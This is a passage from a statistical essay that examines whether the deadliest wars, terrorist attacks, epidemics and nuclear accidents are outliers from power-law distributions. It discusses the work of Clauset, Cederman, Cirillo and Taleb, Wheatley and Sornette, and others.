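Under a power law with a small α, it is normal for one war to account for a large share of all deaths. A power law fitted to the 72 wars in the list with at least 10,000 battle deaths has an α of about 0.53. When α is below 1, the total of all events in a large sample averages 1/(1 − α) times the largest event, or about 2.1 times in this case. The actual total is 1.9 times the deaths of the Second World War. That war killed three times as many soldiers as the First, and with this α the largest event is at least three times the second largest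 in 56% of samples.

Cederman and two colleagues, including Sornette himself, conclude that the Second World War is not an outlier and that the largest wars may come from the same mechanisms as the others.

### Could any war be an outlier?

The DK-test also shows no significant evidence that the world wars are outliers. In a sample of 19 wars since 1789, each with at least 10,000 battle deaths, it gives p = 0.69 for the Second World War alone and 0.66 for the two world wars together.

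But the test has almost no chance of finding an outlier among wars. The smaller wars imply such a heavy tail that p would fall below 0.10 only if the Second World War had killed about 1,400 times as many soldiers as the First, or about 12 billion people, more than have ever been alive at one time. A separate process could have produced the world wars without the test detecting it, so the evidence has to come from how wars grow and whether their pattern has changed.

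### The chance of another war that large

Aaron Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) uses the Correlates of War data, a standard catalogue in political science. The data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The median war killed 7,900 soldiers, and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16,634,907.

Clauset estimated the threshold and exponent together, which left 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths. The density exponent was 1.53 (standard error 0.07), so the tail exponent α is 0.53. He then tested the fit against samples simulated from the fitted law and found that the real wars deviated from it no more than expected by chance (p = 0.78). The intervals between wars were also consistent with a constant yearly probability of war, though the p-value was lower (0.13).

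Under the fitted law, a war that passes the threshold has a probability of (7,061/16,634,907)^0.53, or about 1.6%, of reaching the Second World War's 16.6 million deaths. A new war begins every 1.91 years on average, which makes 52 in a century, and about 28 of them pass the threshold. The chance that at least one war in a century is as large as the Second World War is therefore about 37%. Clauset's estimate is 43%, or one such war every 161 years on average. His is probably higher because he averaged over many refitted laws, and a slightly smaller α raises the chance more than a slightly larger one lowers it.

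This estimate assumes that the process that produces wars has not changed since 1823. Several researchers argue that it changed after the Second World War. There is also evidence of an earlier change, around 1789, before Clauset's data begin.

### The change after 1789

Cederman and colleagues split their list of wars at the French Revolution. The exponent α was 0.65 before 1789 and 0.35 afterwards, so a war ten times larger was about 4.5 times rarer in the earlier period and 2.2 times rarer in the later one. If both periods followed the same law, the probability of a difference this large would be 0.0045.

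To check the date, they compared the wars in the 75 years before each year with those in the 75 years after it. The two sets differed at the 95% level only when the dividing year fell between 1780 and 1790. A search across five centuries could find such a break by chance, but they had predicted the date from their theory beforehand.

Cederman and colleagues take their theory from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who fought against Napoleon. Eighteenth-century states paid for professional armies with taxes collected by coercion. Revolutionary France called on its citizens to fight for the nation, and its rivals had to do the same. Each soldier that one state mobilizes makes it easier for the other to persuade its own citizens to join, which then helps the first state mobilize more. Nationalism reduced the resistance to this feedback, so wars grew further once they started. The shift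 toward larger wars was unchanged when deaths were divided by world economic output per person, a rough allowance for better weapons. Cederman and colleagues also rule out population growth as the cause.

A change of this kind is easy to confuse with a dragon-king. If nationalism altered the process around 1789, all later wars came from the altered process, including the Franco-Prussian War and the world wars. A dragon-king requires a second process that operates alongside the first and produces only a few of the wars in a period. Researchers look for a lasting change by comparing periods, and for dragon-kings by comparing the largest wars with other wars of the same period.

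The world wars can look like outliers when compared with wars from before 1789. If the law from that period had still held, the chance that two of the 19 later wars would be as large as the First World War would have been about 2%. Under the later law it was 54%. That 54% is somewhat circular, because the fit for the later α included the two world wars. Leaving them out gives an α of 0.43 and a chance of 28%, so two wars of that size are still far from surprising.

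A third possibility is that the process changed in 1914 and changed back after 1945, which would be hard to distinguish from a second process over so short a period. Clauset tested a version of this by estimating how unusual the years 1914 to 1939 were. Ten wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the threshold for the largest quarter of wars in his data, began in those years. In simulations with unchanging rules, about 11% of histories contained a stretch as violent, so chance remains a possible explanation.

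### The long peace

In 1986 the historian John Gaddis called the decades without a great-power war after 1945 the "long peace". The psychologist Steven Pinker made the idea famous in 2011 in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. He argues that many kinds of violence have declined because of changes in people's environment, such as the growth of trade and strong states, rather than a change in human nature. He accepts that the distribution of war sizes has a thick tail. In a passage that Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel quote in *After the Hemoclysm*, he calls a war with 100 million deaths extremely unlikely, but "not astronomically unlikely".

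Clauset tested whether the long peace could be due to chance. Five of the wars that began between 1940 and 2003 reached 26,625 battle deaths, an average of one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939. He simulated histories with no trend by keeping the real starting dates of the 95 wars and giving each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939.

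He then calculated that the postwar rate would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it became improbable under unchanging rules. Even if no large war had occurred after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. The postwar rate also looks low mainly in comparison with the period just before it. Between 1823 and 1913 there were nine large wars, about one every ten years.

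This result reflects the weakness of the test as much as the stability of the world. If the true rate of large wars had halved in 1945, the record could not yet show it. Clauset says that his results rule out only a dramatic change, and he told Nautilus that a model that included who fights, where and why might detect a change sooner.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). He fitted separate power laws to wars before and after the Second World War and could not reject the hypothesis that their slopes were the same. In a passage quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023), he argues that if the way wars escalate has not changed, a war larger than both world wars is quite possible within his readers' lifetimes, and that it "could easily be a lot bigger". Richardson's law supports this, since with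 an α of 0.53, a war that surpasses the Second World War has a 30% chance of being more than ten times as large. Braumoeller told Popular Science in *Is War Really In Decline?* that it would take another 70 to 75 years without very big wars to be confident that their rate had fallen.

According to a review published by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, he credits peaceful periods to international orders such as the Concert of Europe, the system of great-power consultation after Napoleon, rather than to pure chance. The review finds his case against a steady decline in the outbreak of conflicts convincing, but calls his case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes "weak and confused". A comparison of two small samples can miss a real difference, so finding none is not evidence that they are the same.

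Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo studied a much longer record, from 60 CE to 2015, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They concentrated on conflicts with more than 50,000 victims and allowed for errors in the historical estimates. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that the time since the last great conflict gave no information about when the next would come, and that the risk of violent conflict had not fallen. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo writes that because large conflicts are usually far apart, a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

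Cirillo and Taleb also found an α below 1, which would make the average war infinitely large. The true average is finite because no war can kill more people than exist, and they estimate it with a method they call the shadow mean.

### Evidence that wars changed around 1950

The statistician Nils Lid Hjort examined the same 95 wars and disagreed with Clauset. In a reply on the University of Oslo website, he looked for the date that best divides the 51 largest wars into two groups with different exponents, and found February 1965, during the Vietnam War. The density exponent was 1.451 before that date and 1.927 after it, so α rose from 0.45 to 0.93. Under the second exponent, a war above the threshold is about 40 times less likely to reach the size of the Second World War than under the first.

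Hjort reports p = 0.007 for the difference, but this is too small because he compared the two groups at the date chosen to make them differ most. Of his two more general tests for a change, one did not reject a constant distribution, and the other, which he had tuned to detect this kind of change, gave p = 0.06.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modeled the whole distribution of battle deaths, not only its tail, and found that it most likely changed in 1950. Hjort told the magazine Apollon that the Korean War was the best guess, but that 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War was also possible. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the same data and again gives 1950, with 1939 and 1965 as other likely dates. It tries to narrow the range by adding a record of how often certain words appear in books, an idea that Pinker suggested.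 This works only if word use changed at the same time as the wars did, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, used different methods and also found changes in the record, including one in the early to mid-19th century. According to Spagat and colleagues, the dates of these changes include 1910 and 1950, and possibly the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s. If the process has changed that often, a single law for 1823 to 2003 averages over several periods. Clauset's 43% would then be the risk for an average century since 1823, which may differ from the risk now.

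None of these studies tests whether the largest wars come from a separate process. A change in 1950 would make later wars smaller on average, but it would not show whether the world wars differed in kind from other wars of their time.

### Deaths, deaths per head and what counts as a war

Much of the dispute comes from how researchers measure a war's size, by total deaths or by deaths as a share of world population. The Napoleonic Wars, including the French Revolutionary Wars before them, killed 1.3 times as many soldiers as the Vietnam War. As a share of world population, they killed more than four times as many, because the population more than tripled between the two.

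Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population because this assumes that a larger population anywhere makes every war larger. Doubling Canada's population would then raise the expected deaths in a war in Yemen. Because world population has grown so much since 1800, dividing by it also makes almost any record of violence appear to decline. Hjort answers that deaths per head measure the risk to a randomly chosen person. Spagat and colleagues compare the measure with a homicide rate. India has far more murders than El Salvador but a much lower murder rate, and the two figures are useful for different purposes.

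Deaths per head are the natural measure of how dangerous war is to an individual. But testing whether the process that generates wars has changed requires a theory of how population affects war, and simply dividing deaths by population is a crude one.

The choice of which wars to include matters at least as much. The Correlates of War list of wars between states includes early conflicts only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also leaves out the Taiping rebellion in China and the American Civil War. Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. It includes wars with at least 500 battlefield deaths, whether or not the opponents were states.

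The 19th century looks much more violent in these data. They calculated how many wars would have started between 1951 and 2011 if the rate of 1800 to 1950 had continued. The table compares that prediction with the actual number for wars of different minimum sizes. The last row applies the same calculation to their counts of the largest wars.

| Minimum battle deaths | Wars expected, 1951–2011 | Wars observed |
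|---|---|---|
| 500 (all wars in the data) | 82 | 49 |
| 4,178 (the median) | 40 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |

If the rate had not changed, the fall in the first row would have a probability below 0.0001, and the fall in the second row would have a probability just above 0.03. The largest wars show no fall, although four wars are too few to rule one out. Measuring wars by deaths per head gives stronger evidence of decline, and that evidence extends to wars that would kill about 200,000 people at today's population. Pinker's case is therefore strongest for small and medium-sized wars, while Clauset and Braumoeller focus mainly on the very largest.

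Researchers also have to decide where one war ends and another begins. Cederman and colleagues merge all fighting in a common causal sequence unless at least twelve months of peace interrupt it, so they count the campaigns of Germany and Japan as a single Second World War. Cirillo and Taleb split any conflict longer than 25 years. Some historians treat 1914 to 1945 as one conflict, which would be 14 times the size of the next largest war since 1789. With an α of 0.35, a gap that wide still appears in 40% of samples.

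Death counts for the same war also differ between datasets. The Second World War has 16.6 million battle deaths in Clauset's data and 26.5 million in the list that Cederman and colleagues use.

These datasets all end before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Spagat and colleagues wrote that year that the war had almost surely entered the largest quarter of wars in their data. They calculated that four wars of that size in the 20 years after 2011 would make the decline in such wars statistically insignificant. Clauset's postwar rate of one large war every 12.8 years implies about two between 2003 and 2026, so the war in Ukraine alone does not end the pattern called the long peace.

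### How wars become large

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, looked for the process directly by following yearly battle deaths within civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's, so a ratio of 2 means that deaths doubled.

In civil wars, the number of deaths most often stayed the same from one year to the next, partly because the data often spread a war's total evenly over several years. Otherwise, increases and decreases of the same proportion were about equally likely. In any year, a war had about a 10% chance of becoming at least twice as deadly and a 1% chance of becoming ten or more times as deadly. Large wars became large by escalating, and they did not usually last longer than others or begin with heavy fighting.

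Clauset and colleagues then simulated wars. For each one they drew a duration and a number of first-year deaths from the historical record, and multiplied the deaths each year by an escalation factor also drawn from the record. This resembles the proportional growth that can produce a power law in city sizes, where a city's disappearance corresponds to peace. The simulation reproduced the sizes of civil wars with no fitted parameters. Without escalation, it produced too few wars of intermediate size.

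Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to de-escalate, but the few large interstate wars in the data did not. Clauset and colleagues therefore made escalation equally likely at every size in their simulation of interstate wars. After they raised the first-year deaths twentyfold and allowed two changes in intensity per year, the simulated sizes closely matched those of all 95 interstate wars since 1823, including the largest.

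This is the best evidence that one process is enough to explain wars of every size. But the researchers adjusted the interstate version to fit, and other adjustments worked as well. The interstate data contain only 22 conflicts and start in 1946, so they include neither world war. The simulation shows that a world war could arise by ordinary escalation, but the data cannot show whether either of them did.

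If the model is right, there is little warning that a war will become one of the largest, because its early years look like those of many wars that stayed small and one escalation does not make another more likely. Clauset and colleagues used the model to forecast deaths in hypothetical civil wars in four countries, and most of the forecasts ranged from 1,000 to a million.

### The attacks of September 2001

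Terrorist attacks are far more numerous than wars, and their death tolls are less heavy-tailed. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) analyzed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. In these data, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, and the next largest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500. For attacks with at least ten deaths, the density exponent was 2.4, so α is 1.4.

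They removed the New York attack before fitting, so that it could not influence the law used to judge it. They then resampled the remaining attacks 10,000 times, with replacement, refitted the law each time and averaged the results. The average chance that a single attack would kill at least 2,749 people was 0.000027. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives about a 30% chance of at least one attack that deadly.

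Because other curves fitted the data about as well as a power law, they repeated the calculation with two of them.

| Model of the tail | Chance of at least one attack this large, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

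Clauset and Woodard conclude that the September 11 attack was not an outlier, and that large and small attacks may not come from fundamentally different processes.

The gap between the two largest attacks makes the case less clear. With an α of 1.4, the largest event is at least 5.5 times the second largest in only 9% of samples, just under the 10% level that Pisarenko and Sornette accept as evidence of a dragon-king. The two calculations differ because the New York attack was not especially large for the fitted law, but the attacks just below it were fewer or smaller than expected. The law predicts between four and five attacks with at least 500 deaths, and the record has only two. This is weak evidence for a separate process, because a tail that bends downward would also produce the gap. However, the lognormal model, which has such a tail, gives only an 11% chance of an attack as large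 as New York's.

The result also depends on which attacks are analyzed together. International attacks, in which the attackers and the target come from different countries, make up 12% of the data and have a much heavier tail, with an α of 0.93. For international attacks alone, Clauset and Woodard estimate a 48% chance of one this large.

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* treats attacks as independent draws from an unchanging distribution. One published response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), objects that attacks cluster, with one setting off others, much as earthquakes do. It also questions whether past frequencies are a good guide to rare human acts. In 1864 no American president had been assassinated, so a forecast based on past frequency would have predicted no assassinations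 in the next 40 years, but three presidents were assassinated in that time.

Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance that another attack as large as the New York attack would occur from 2012 to 2021. If deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, the chance was between 19% and 46%, depending on the model. It was 4% to 12% at 400 attacks a year and 64% to 94% at 10,000. No attack that large took place in those ten years. At 2,000 attacks a year, this was the more likely outcome under all three models, so it does little to show which of them is right.

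## Epidemics

Wars are so few that the DK-test could hardly have found an outlier among them. Epidemics are far more numerous, and Wheatley and Sornette concluded that several of them are dragon-kings. They used a list of 1,368 outbreaks of infectious disease between 1900 and 2015, most of which killed 50 people or fewer. The list either omits pandemics, which spread across many countries, or counts their deaths in only one country, so they added four influenza pandemics by hand. The "Spanish flu" of 1918, the Asian flu of 1957 and the Hong Kong flu of 1968 each killed more than a million people, and the swine flu of 2009 killed at least 150,000.

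Wheatley and Sornette built the null model from later outbreaks because the early records are patchy. The 168 outbreaks since 1960 with more than 300 deaths follow a power law with an α of 1.05 (standard error 0.08), and a test of fit gave p = 0.8. Proportional growth with entry and exit can produce an exponent near 1, and they regard it as a natural model of ordinary epidemics. They then tested the 14 events with more than 10,000 deaths, 13 of which they date before 1960. The smallest was a cholera outbreak in Egypt in 1947 that killed 10,276 people. They report that even this one is an outlier under the DK-test (p = 0.002) and infer that the larger ones must be too.

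### The Egyptian cholera outbreak

The reported p-value does not match the paper's own data. The sample consisted of the cholera outbreak and the 167 outbreaks since 1960 with between 300 and 10,000 deaths. According to the paper, 20 outbreaks since 1960 killed more than 4,300 people, and only one or two of those killed more than 10,000. The second-largest outbreak in the sample therefore killed at least 4,300 people, and the top gap in log size is at most

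ln(10,276/4,300) = 0.87.

The other rank-weighted gaps average about 1/1.05, or 0.95, so the DK-test's ratio T is at most about 0.92. This gives

p ≥ (1 + 0.92/167)^−167 ≈ 0.40.

The true value of p is probably closer to 0.9, because with 18 or 19 outbreaks between 4,300 and 10,000 deaths, the largest of them probably killed nearly 10,000 people. For p to be 0.002, the cholera outbreak would have to be about 400 times as large as the second-largest outbreak, which would then have killed about 26 people, fewer than any outbreak in the sample.

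The fitted law leads to the same conclusion. Among 168 outbreaks with more than 300 deaths, it predicts that about four would have at least 10,276 deaths, and that about 98% of samples of this size would contain at least one outbreak that large.

The error invalidates the argument that every larger event must be an outlier, but some larger events still qualify as outliers when tested individually. If swine flu, with 150,000 deaths, replaces the cholera outbreak in the sample, p is between 0.02 and 0.06. If the 1918 flu, with 50 million deaths, replaces it, p is below 0.001.

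### Which outbreaks the sample contains

The largest pandemics stand out partly because of how Wheatley and Sornette assembled the data. A pandemic that killed 2,000 people in each of 100 countries would appear in the original list as many modest outbreaks, or not at all. Adding its worldwide total creates one event of 200,000 deaths in a sample where almost everything else is a national count. They added only very large pandemics, not small multi-country outbreaks such as SARS, which killed fewer than 1,000 people. This procedure would produce a gap between pandemics and other outbreaks even if all epidemics followed a single power law.

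The comparison between outbreaks before and after 1960 is also uneven. Only 16 events recorded before 1960 killed more than 50 people, and 13 of those killed more than 10,000. If the law fitted to modern outbreaks had held earlier, 13 events of that size would imply about 500 outbreaks with more than 300 deaths, three times as many as in the modern period and nearly all missing from the record. Wheatley and Sornette acknowledge that smaller outbreaks went unrecorded, which is why they used the later sample as a stand-in. But that many outbreaks is plausible for a world with few vaccines and, until the 1940s, almost no antibiotics. The larger number of outbreaks would explain how many events killed more than 10,000 people, but not one that killed 50 million.

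The cutoff of 10,000 deaths classes some events that the null model predicts as suspected outliers. The paper also counts only one event above the cutoff since 1960, although the Hong Kong flu and swine flu both exceeded it. It omits AIDS, which by the paper's own estimate had killed about 36 million people by 2014. If the modern sample included AIDS, the 1918 flu would be only 1.4 times as large as the largest epidemic since 1960.

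### What made 1918 so deadly

Wheatley and Sornette also describe a separate process for the 1918 flu, which they say infected a third of the world's population. By their account, the first cases appeared in Kansas in January 1918, and by March more than 100 soldiers had fallen ill at an army camp where over 5,000 recruits were training. Most of the recruits were farmers, who had regular contact with animals and less resistance to viruses than men from cities. Crowding spread the disease through the camp, and troopships carried it to Europe, where American soldiers infected British and French troops, who infected the Germans.

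Governments concealed the 1918 influenza to protect morale. President Woodrow Wilson never publicly acknowledged it, and censorship and propaganda let it spread without preventive measures. It became known as the "Spanish flu" because newspapers in neutral Spain reported on it honestly. Wheatley and Sornette conclude that two mechanisms amplified the epidemic: the exceptional mixing of people through troop movements and a rare absence of prevention and treatment.

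Both mechanisms raise the number of people each patient infects. That number varies from one epidemic to another, so a high value does not by itself indicate a different process. The mechanisms also do not fully explain the death toll, because the share of patients who died varied between waves. *Have Diagnostics, Therapies, and Vaccines Made the Difference* compares the 1918 flu with COVID-19 and describes three waves of the flu. The first, in the spring and summer of 1918, spread around the world but killed only about 0.1% of patients, as ordinary influenza does. The second, between September and November, killed 2% to 4%, and the third about 1%.

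Troops were already moving between continents during the mild first wave, and wartime censorship was in force. If all 500 million infections had been as mild as those of the first wave, about 500,000 people would have died. The second wave's higher death rate therefore matters at least as much to the death toll as the spread does. People who had survived the first wave were protected in the second, so an entirely different virus is unlikely. Whatever made the second wave deadlier is a better candidate for a separate process than the troopships. For the other suspected outliers, Wheatley and Sornette say only that each probably had its own catalyst.

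### One law for 2,500 years

The 1918 flu looks much less unusual beside other major epidemics. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (*Nature Physics*), Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, they estimated 1/α at 1.62 (standard error 0.52), so the tail exponent α is about 0.62.

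As with wars, the fitted law therefore has an infinite mean. To check this, they divided the largest death toll by the total for all epidemics, recalculating the ratio as they added each epidemic. If the mean were finite, the ratio would eventually fall to zero, and it did not. They estimate the real average with the shadow mean, as they did for wars, and concede that more data might show the mean to be finite even without the limit set by world population.

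The largest epidemics in this list are not outliers. The Black Death, with 137.5 million deaths, is 2.2 times as large as the second-largest, the Plague of Justinian. The 1918 flu ranks third, with an estimated 58.5 million deaths. For the 25 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths, the DK-test gives p of about 0.75 for the Black Death alone and 0.9 for the three largest together.

The physicist Álvaro Corral disputes that the data show a power law. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), he fitted a lognormal to the same 72 epidemics, and it described the whole list well (p = 0.94). A power law described only the 43 epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, and its exponent α rose with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 360,000 and above 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal would produce this steady rise, but a true power law with α below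 1 would not.

Corral then simulated samples of 72 epidemics from the fitted lognormal. The samples reproduced the pattern in the ratio of the largest toll to the sum, so that pattern cannot rule out a finite mean. He also applied a test that chooses between the lognormal and the power law. The test accepted the power law for the 21 largest real epidemics, but in samples simulated from the lognormal, it also accepted the power law for the 23 largest epidemics on average.

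The list is incomplete. Between 737 and 1485 it contains only the Black Death, while 11 of its epidemics have started since 2008. Corral names ten years in which Spain alone had epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, all missing from the list. Cirillo and Taleb had tested the effect of gaps by removing up to seven epidemics at random and refitting the law, and 1/α stayed above 1. Corral points out that removing events cannot correct for a record biased toward very large ones.

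Corral's objection concerns the shape of the tail and does not help the case for dragon-kings. His power law predicts between two and three epidemics as large as the Black Death, and his lognormal predicts 0.9. One has occurred, so no second process is needed to explain it under either curve.

### The chance of another 1918

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) defines an epidemic's intensity as its deaths divided by the world population and by its duration in years. The dataset covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had known death tolls. It excludes later epidemics because vaccines and treatments ended many of them. Intensities followed a single curve over almost four orders of magnitude, with a power-law tail and an α of 0.71.

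The 1918 flu killed about 5.7 people per thousand per year. Under the fitted curve, about 0.35% of epidemics, or 1.4 of the 395, would be at least that intense, so the 1918 flu is not an outlier on this measure either.

The yearly chance of such an event also depends on how many epidemics begin. If P(i) is the probability that an epidemic stays below intensity i, then the probability that all n epidemics in a year do so is P(i)^n. Marani and colleagues average this over 20-year periods, using the number of epidemics recorded in each year. By this method, the chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu has varied eightfold since 1600, even though the probability distribution of intensity stayed the same.

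*Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) substantially changed the estimates. The summary box on the first page of the corrected article still gives the old lifetime probability of 38%.

| Estimate | Marani and colleagues, 2021 version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic like 1918, range since 1600 | 0.27% to 1.9% | 0.11% to 0.89% |
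| Average wait for one at present | 400 years | 879 years |
| Average wait for one as intense as COVID-19 | 59 years | 129 years |
| Chance within 100 years of one eight times as intense as COVID-19 | 38% | 17% |

The last row is meant to represent COVID-19 without lockdowns and other restrictions. Marani and colleagues estimate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible within decades because of environmental change, the wait for another pandemic like that of 1918 would fall to 292 years. All the present-day figures assume that the pre-1945 curve still holds, though modern medicine may have changed it.

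### Where COVID-19 falls

Most of these analyses were written before anyone knew how many people COVID-19 would kill. The World Health Organization's *World health statistics 2026* estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier trends) from 2020 to 2023. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths in the same period.

Cirillo and Taleb added COVID-19 to their list of epidemics in April 2020 with about 133,500 deaths, below the threshold for their tail. It would now rank fifth with 22.1 million deaths, between AIDS and the plague pandemic that began in 1855, or eighth with 7.0 million. Ranked by the share of world population killed, it would be twelfth using the larger figure.

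Corral estimated the final toll when deaths had reached one million, and presented the estimate only as a mathematical exercise. Past epidemics that reached one million deaths killed about 21 million people on average. The lognormal gave an expected toll of 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gave an infinite one. The 21 million average is very close to the WHO estimate, but this is largely luck, since half of those past epidemics killed fewer than 2.3 million people. The three answers differ almost entirely because of the choice of model.

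Marani and colleagues estimated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once in 129 years, based on 2.5 million deaths a year. The WHO estimate implies about 5.5 million deaths a year, or 0.7 per thousand people. Interpolating between Marani and colleagues' published figures for that higher rate gives an expected wait of a little over 200 years. Even at the higher rate, COVID-19 was about an eighth as intense as the 1918 flu.

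COVID-19 would be a clear outlier by Wheatley and Sornette's method. Adding it to their modern outbreaks with between 300 and 10,000 deaths gives p of about 0.001 or less, using either excess or reported deaths. Keeping the Hong Kong flu and swine flu in the sample raises p to about 0.05 with excess deaths and 0.15 with reported deaths. If AIDS is also kept in, COVID-19 is no longer the largest event.

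### Growth is always feedback

Every infection in an epidemic comes from an earlier one, so researchers cannot treat feedback as a sign that a special process has taken over, as they can in markets or wars. The basic measure is the reproduction number R, the average number of people one patient infects, which is the branching ratio of the cascade.

Below R = 1 every outbreak dies out. At R = 1.5, if people mix at random and nobody takes precautions, about 42% of outbreaks die out, after an average of fewer than three cases, and the rest infect about 58% of the population. The same process produces both groups, as it does with the runaway cascades at a branching ratio of 1.1, but an outlier test could easily identify the larger outbreaks as dragon-kings.

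Differences in growth rate can also produce a heavy tail without any threshold. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* notes that pandemic deaths can follow a power law with no defined mean even though growth rates are thin-tailed. Suppose deaths start at L and grow at a rate r for a time t, so that the total is L·e^(rt). If r varies between epidemics along an exponential curve with mean m, then

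P(deaths > x) = P(r > ln(x/L)/t) = (L/x)^(1/(mt)),

which is a power law with α = 1/(mt). For α to be 0.62, an epidemic with average growth must multiply its deaths by about five. One that grows five times as fast, which happens in about 0.7% of cases, multiplies them by more than 3,000. A fivefold difference in growth rate becomes a 600-fold difference in deaths.

Corral describes the historical record as a mixture of epidemics with different values of R. He suggests that the mixture might follow a power law because people take measures that reduce R when deaths mount and relax them as the danger passes. This could keep R close to 1, much as the sandpile keeps itself at its critical point. The simplest version of this model gives α = 1/2, and superspreaders, who infect unusually many people, would raise α.

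Wheatley and Sornette could reply, as they do for self-exciting markets, that an outbreak with R above 1 is a dragon-king because it is in a different regime, but the term would then cover most sizable epidemics, not only the largest. R is above 1 in any epidemic that keeps growing, including the measles outbreak that killed 40,000 people in Fiji in 1875.

A more useful criterion is whether R or the death rate rises because the epidemic has grown. WHO attributes the 2021 peak of 10.4 million excess deaths partly to severe strain on health systems, which meets this criterion because more patients made each patient more likely to die. Looking for the same feedback in earlier pandemics would require deaths by day or month, but the historical lists have only one total for each epidemic.

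## Nuclear accidents

Serious nuclear accidents are better documented than most epidemics because investigators work out what failed, in what order and why. Researchers can use these records to test whether the worst accidents come from a different process than smaller ones.

Reactor designers rely on a series of barriers, a principle that spread after a 1957 accident at Windscale in Britain. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the core, and in most designs a containment building encloses the vessel. Fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails for long enough, the core melts and can break through the barriers from inside.

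### Two lists of outliers

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 that caused at least one death or $50,000 of damage. They estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including property, cleanup, evacuation, lost output and fines, and added $6 million for each death. For 33 accidents they also had a logarithmic score for the radiation released, on which each additional point means ten times as much radiation.

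Wheatley and Sornette looked for outliers in a slightly larger version of the list, with 184 events. Fukushima caused about 60% of the total damage. A power law with a very heavy tail can explain this share, as it can the Second World War's share of battle deaths. For the nuclear accidents, α would be about 0.4.

They identified four outliers by radiation and three by cost. The costs changed considerably in the 2016 version of the data, which Hakner (2016) summarizes in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*.

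| Accident | Radiation score | Cost, 2015 list | Cost, 2016 list | Outlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 8.0 | $32 billion | $259 billion | Radiation and cost |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 7.9 | $2.8 billion | $11 billion | Radiation |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 7.5 | $166 billion | $166 billion | Radiation and cost |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | 7.3 | $2.4 billion | Not in the top 15 | Radiation |
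| Monju (Tsuruga), 1995 | None | $15.5 billion | $15.5 billion | Cost |

The four radiation outliers form a tight cluster. Kyshtym's release, the smallest of the four, was about 130 times larger than the next one in the 2015 list, at the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado. Under the law fitted to the smaller releases, releases ten times larger are about half as common. That law predicts about one release at least as large as Kyshtym's among the 15 largest, but there were four.

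The tests disagree about whether this is significant.

| Test for four outliers by radiation | p, top 15 releases | p, top 20 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Outward test | 0.015 (finds four) | 0.67 |
| DK-test | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Inward test | 0.48 | 0.84 |

With a sample of only 15 releases, Wheatley and Sornette rely on the mixture model because the other tests are weak at detecting a cluster. Their simulations support that choice, but also show that the model gives false alarms in 16% of samples of 15 at a nominal level of 10%. The p-value is also in doubt, because their earlier paper with Sovacool reports the same fitted parameters from a sample of the same size but gives p as 0.04.

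The evidence from cost is weaker. The DK-test gives p = 0.05 for the three costliest accidents in the smaller samples, while the mixture model finds no evidence of dragon-kings. For the seven costliest accidents since 1980 in the revised list, the DK-test gives p of about 0.08 for the top three together and 0.41 for Chernobyl and Fukushima alone. The result depends on counting Monju as an outlier, because its cost is also far above the $2.1 billion of the next accident.

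### Why the lists differ

Only Chernobyl and Fukushima are on both lists. Wheatley and Sornette attribute the difference to location. They argue that releases above some threshold grow out of control, and that the damage then depends on what is nearby. In their data, Fukushima cost 60 times as much as Three Mile Island, although its radiation score was lower. Within a single site, however, the two measures are correlated. Across 17 releases at Sellafield, the British reprocessing complex, the radiation score explained half of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

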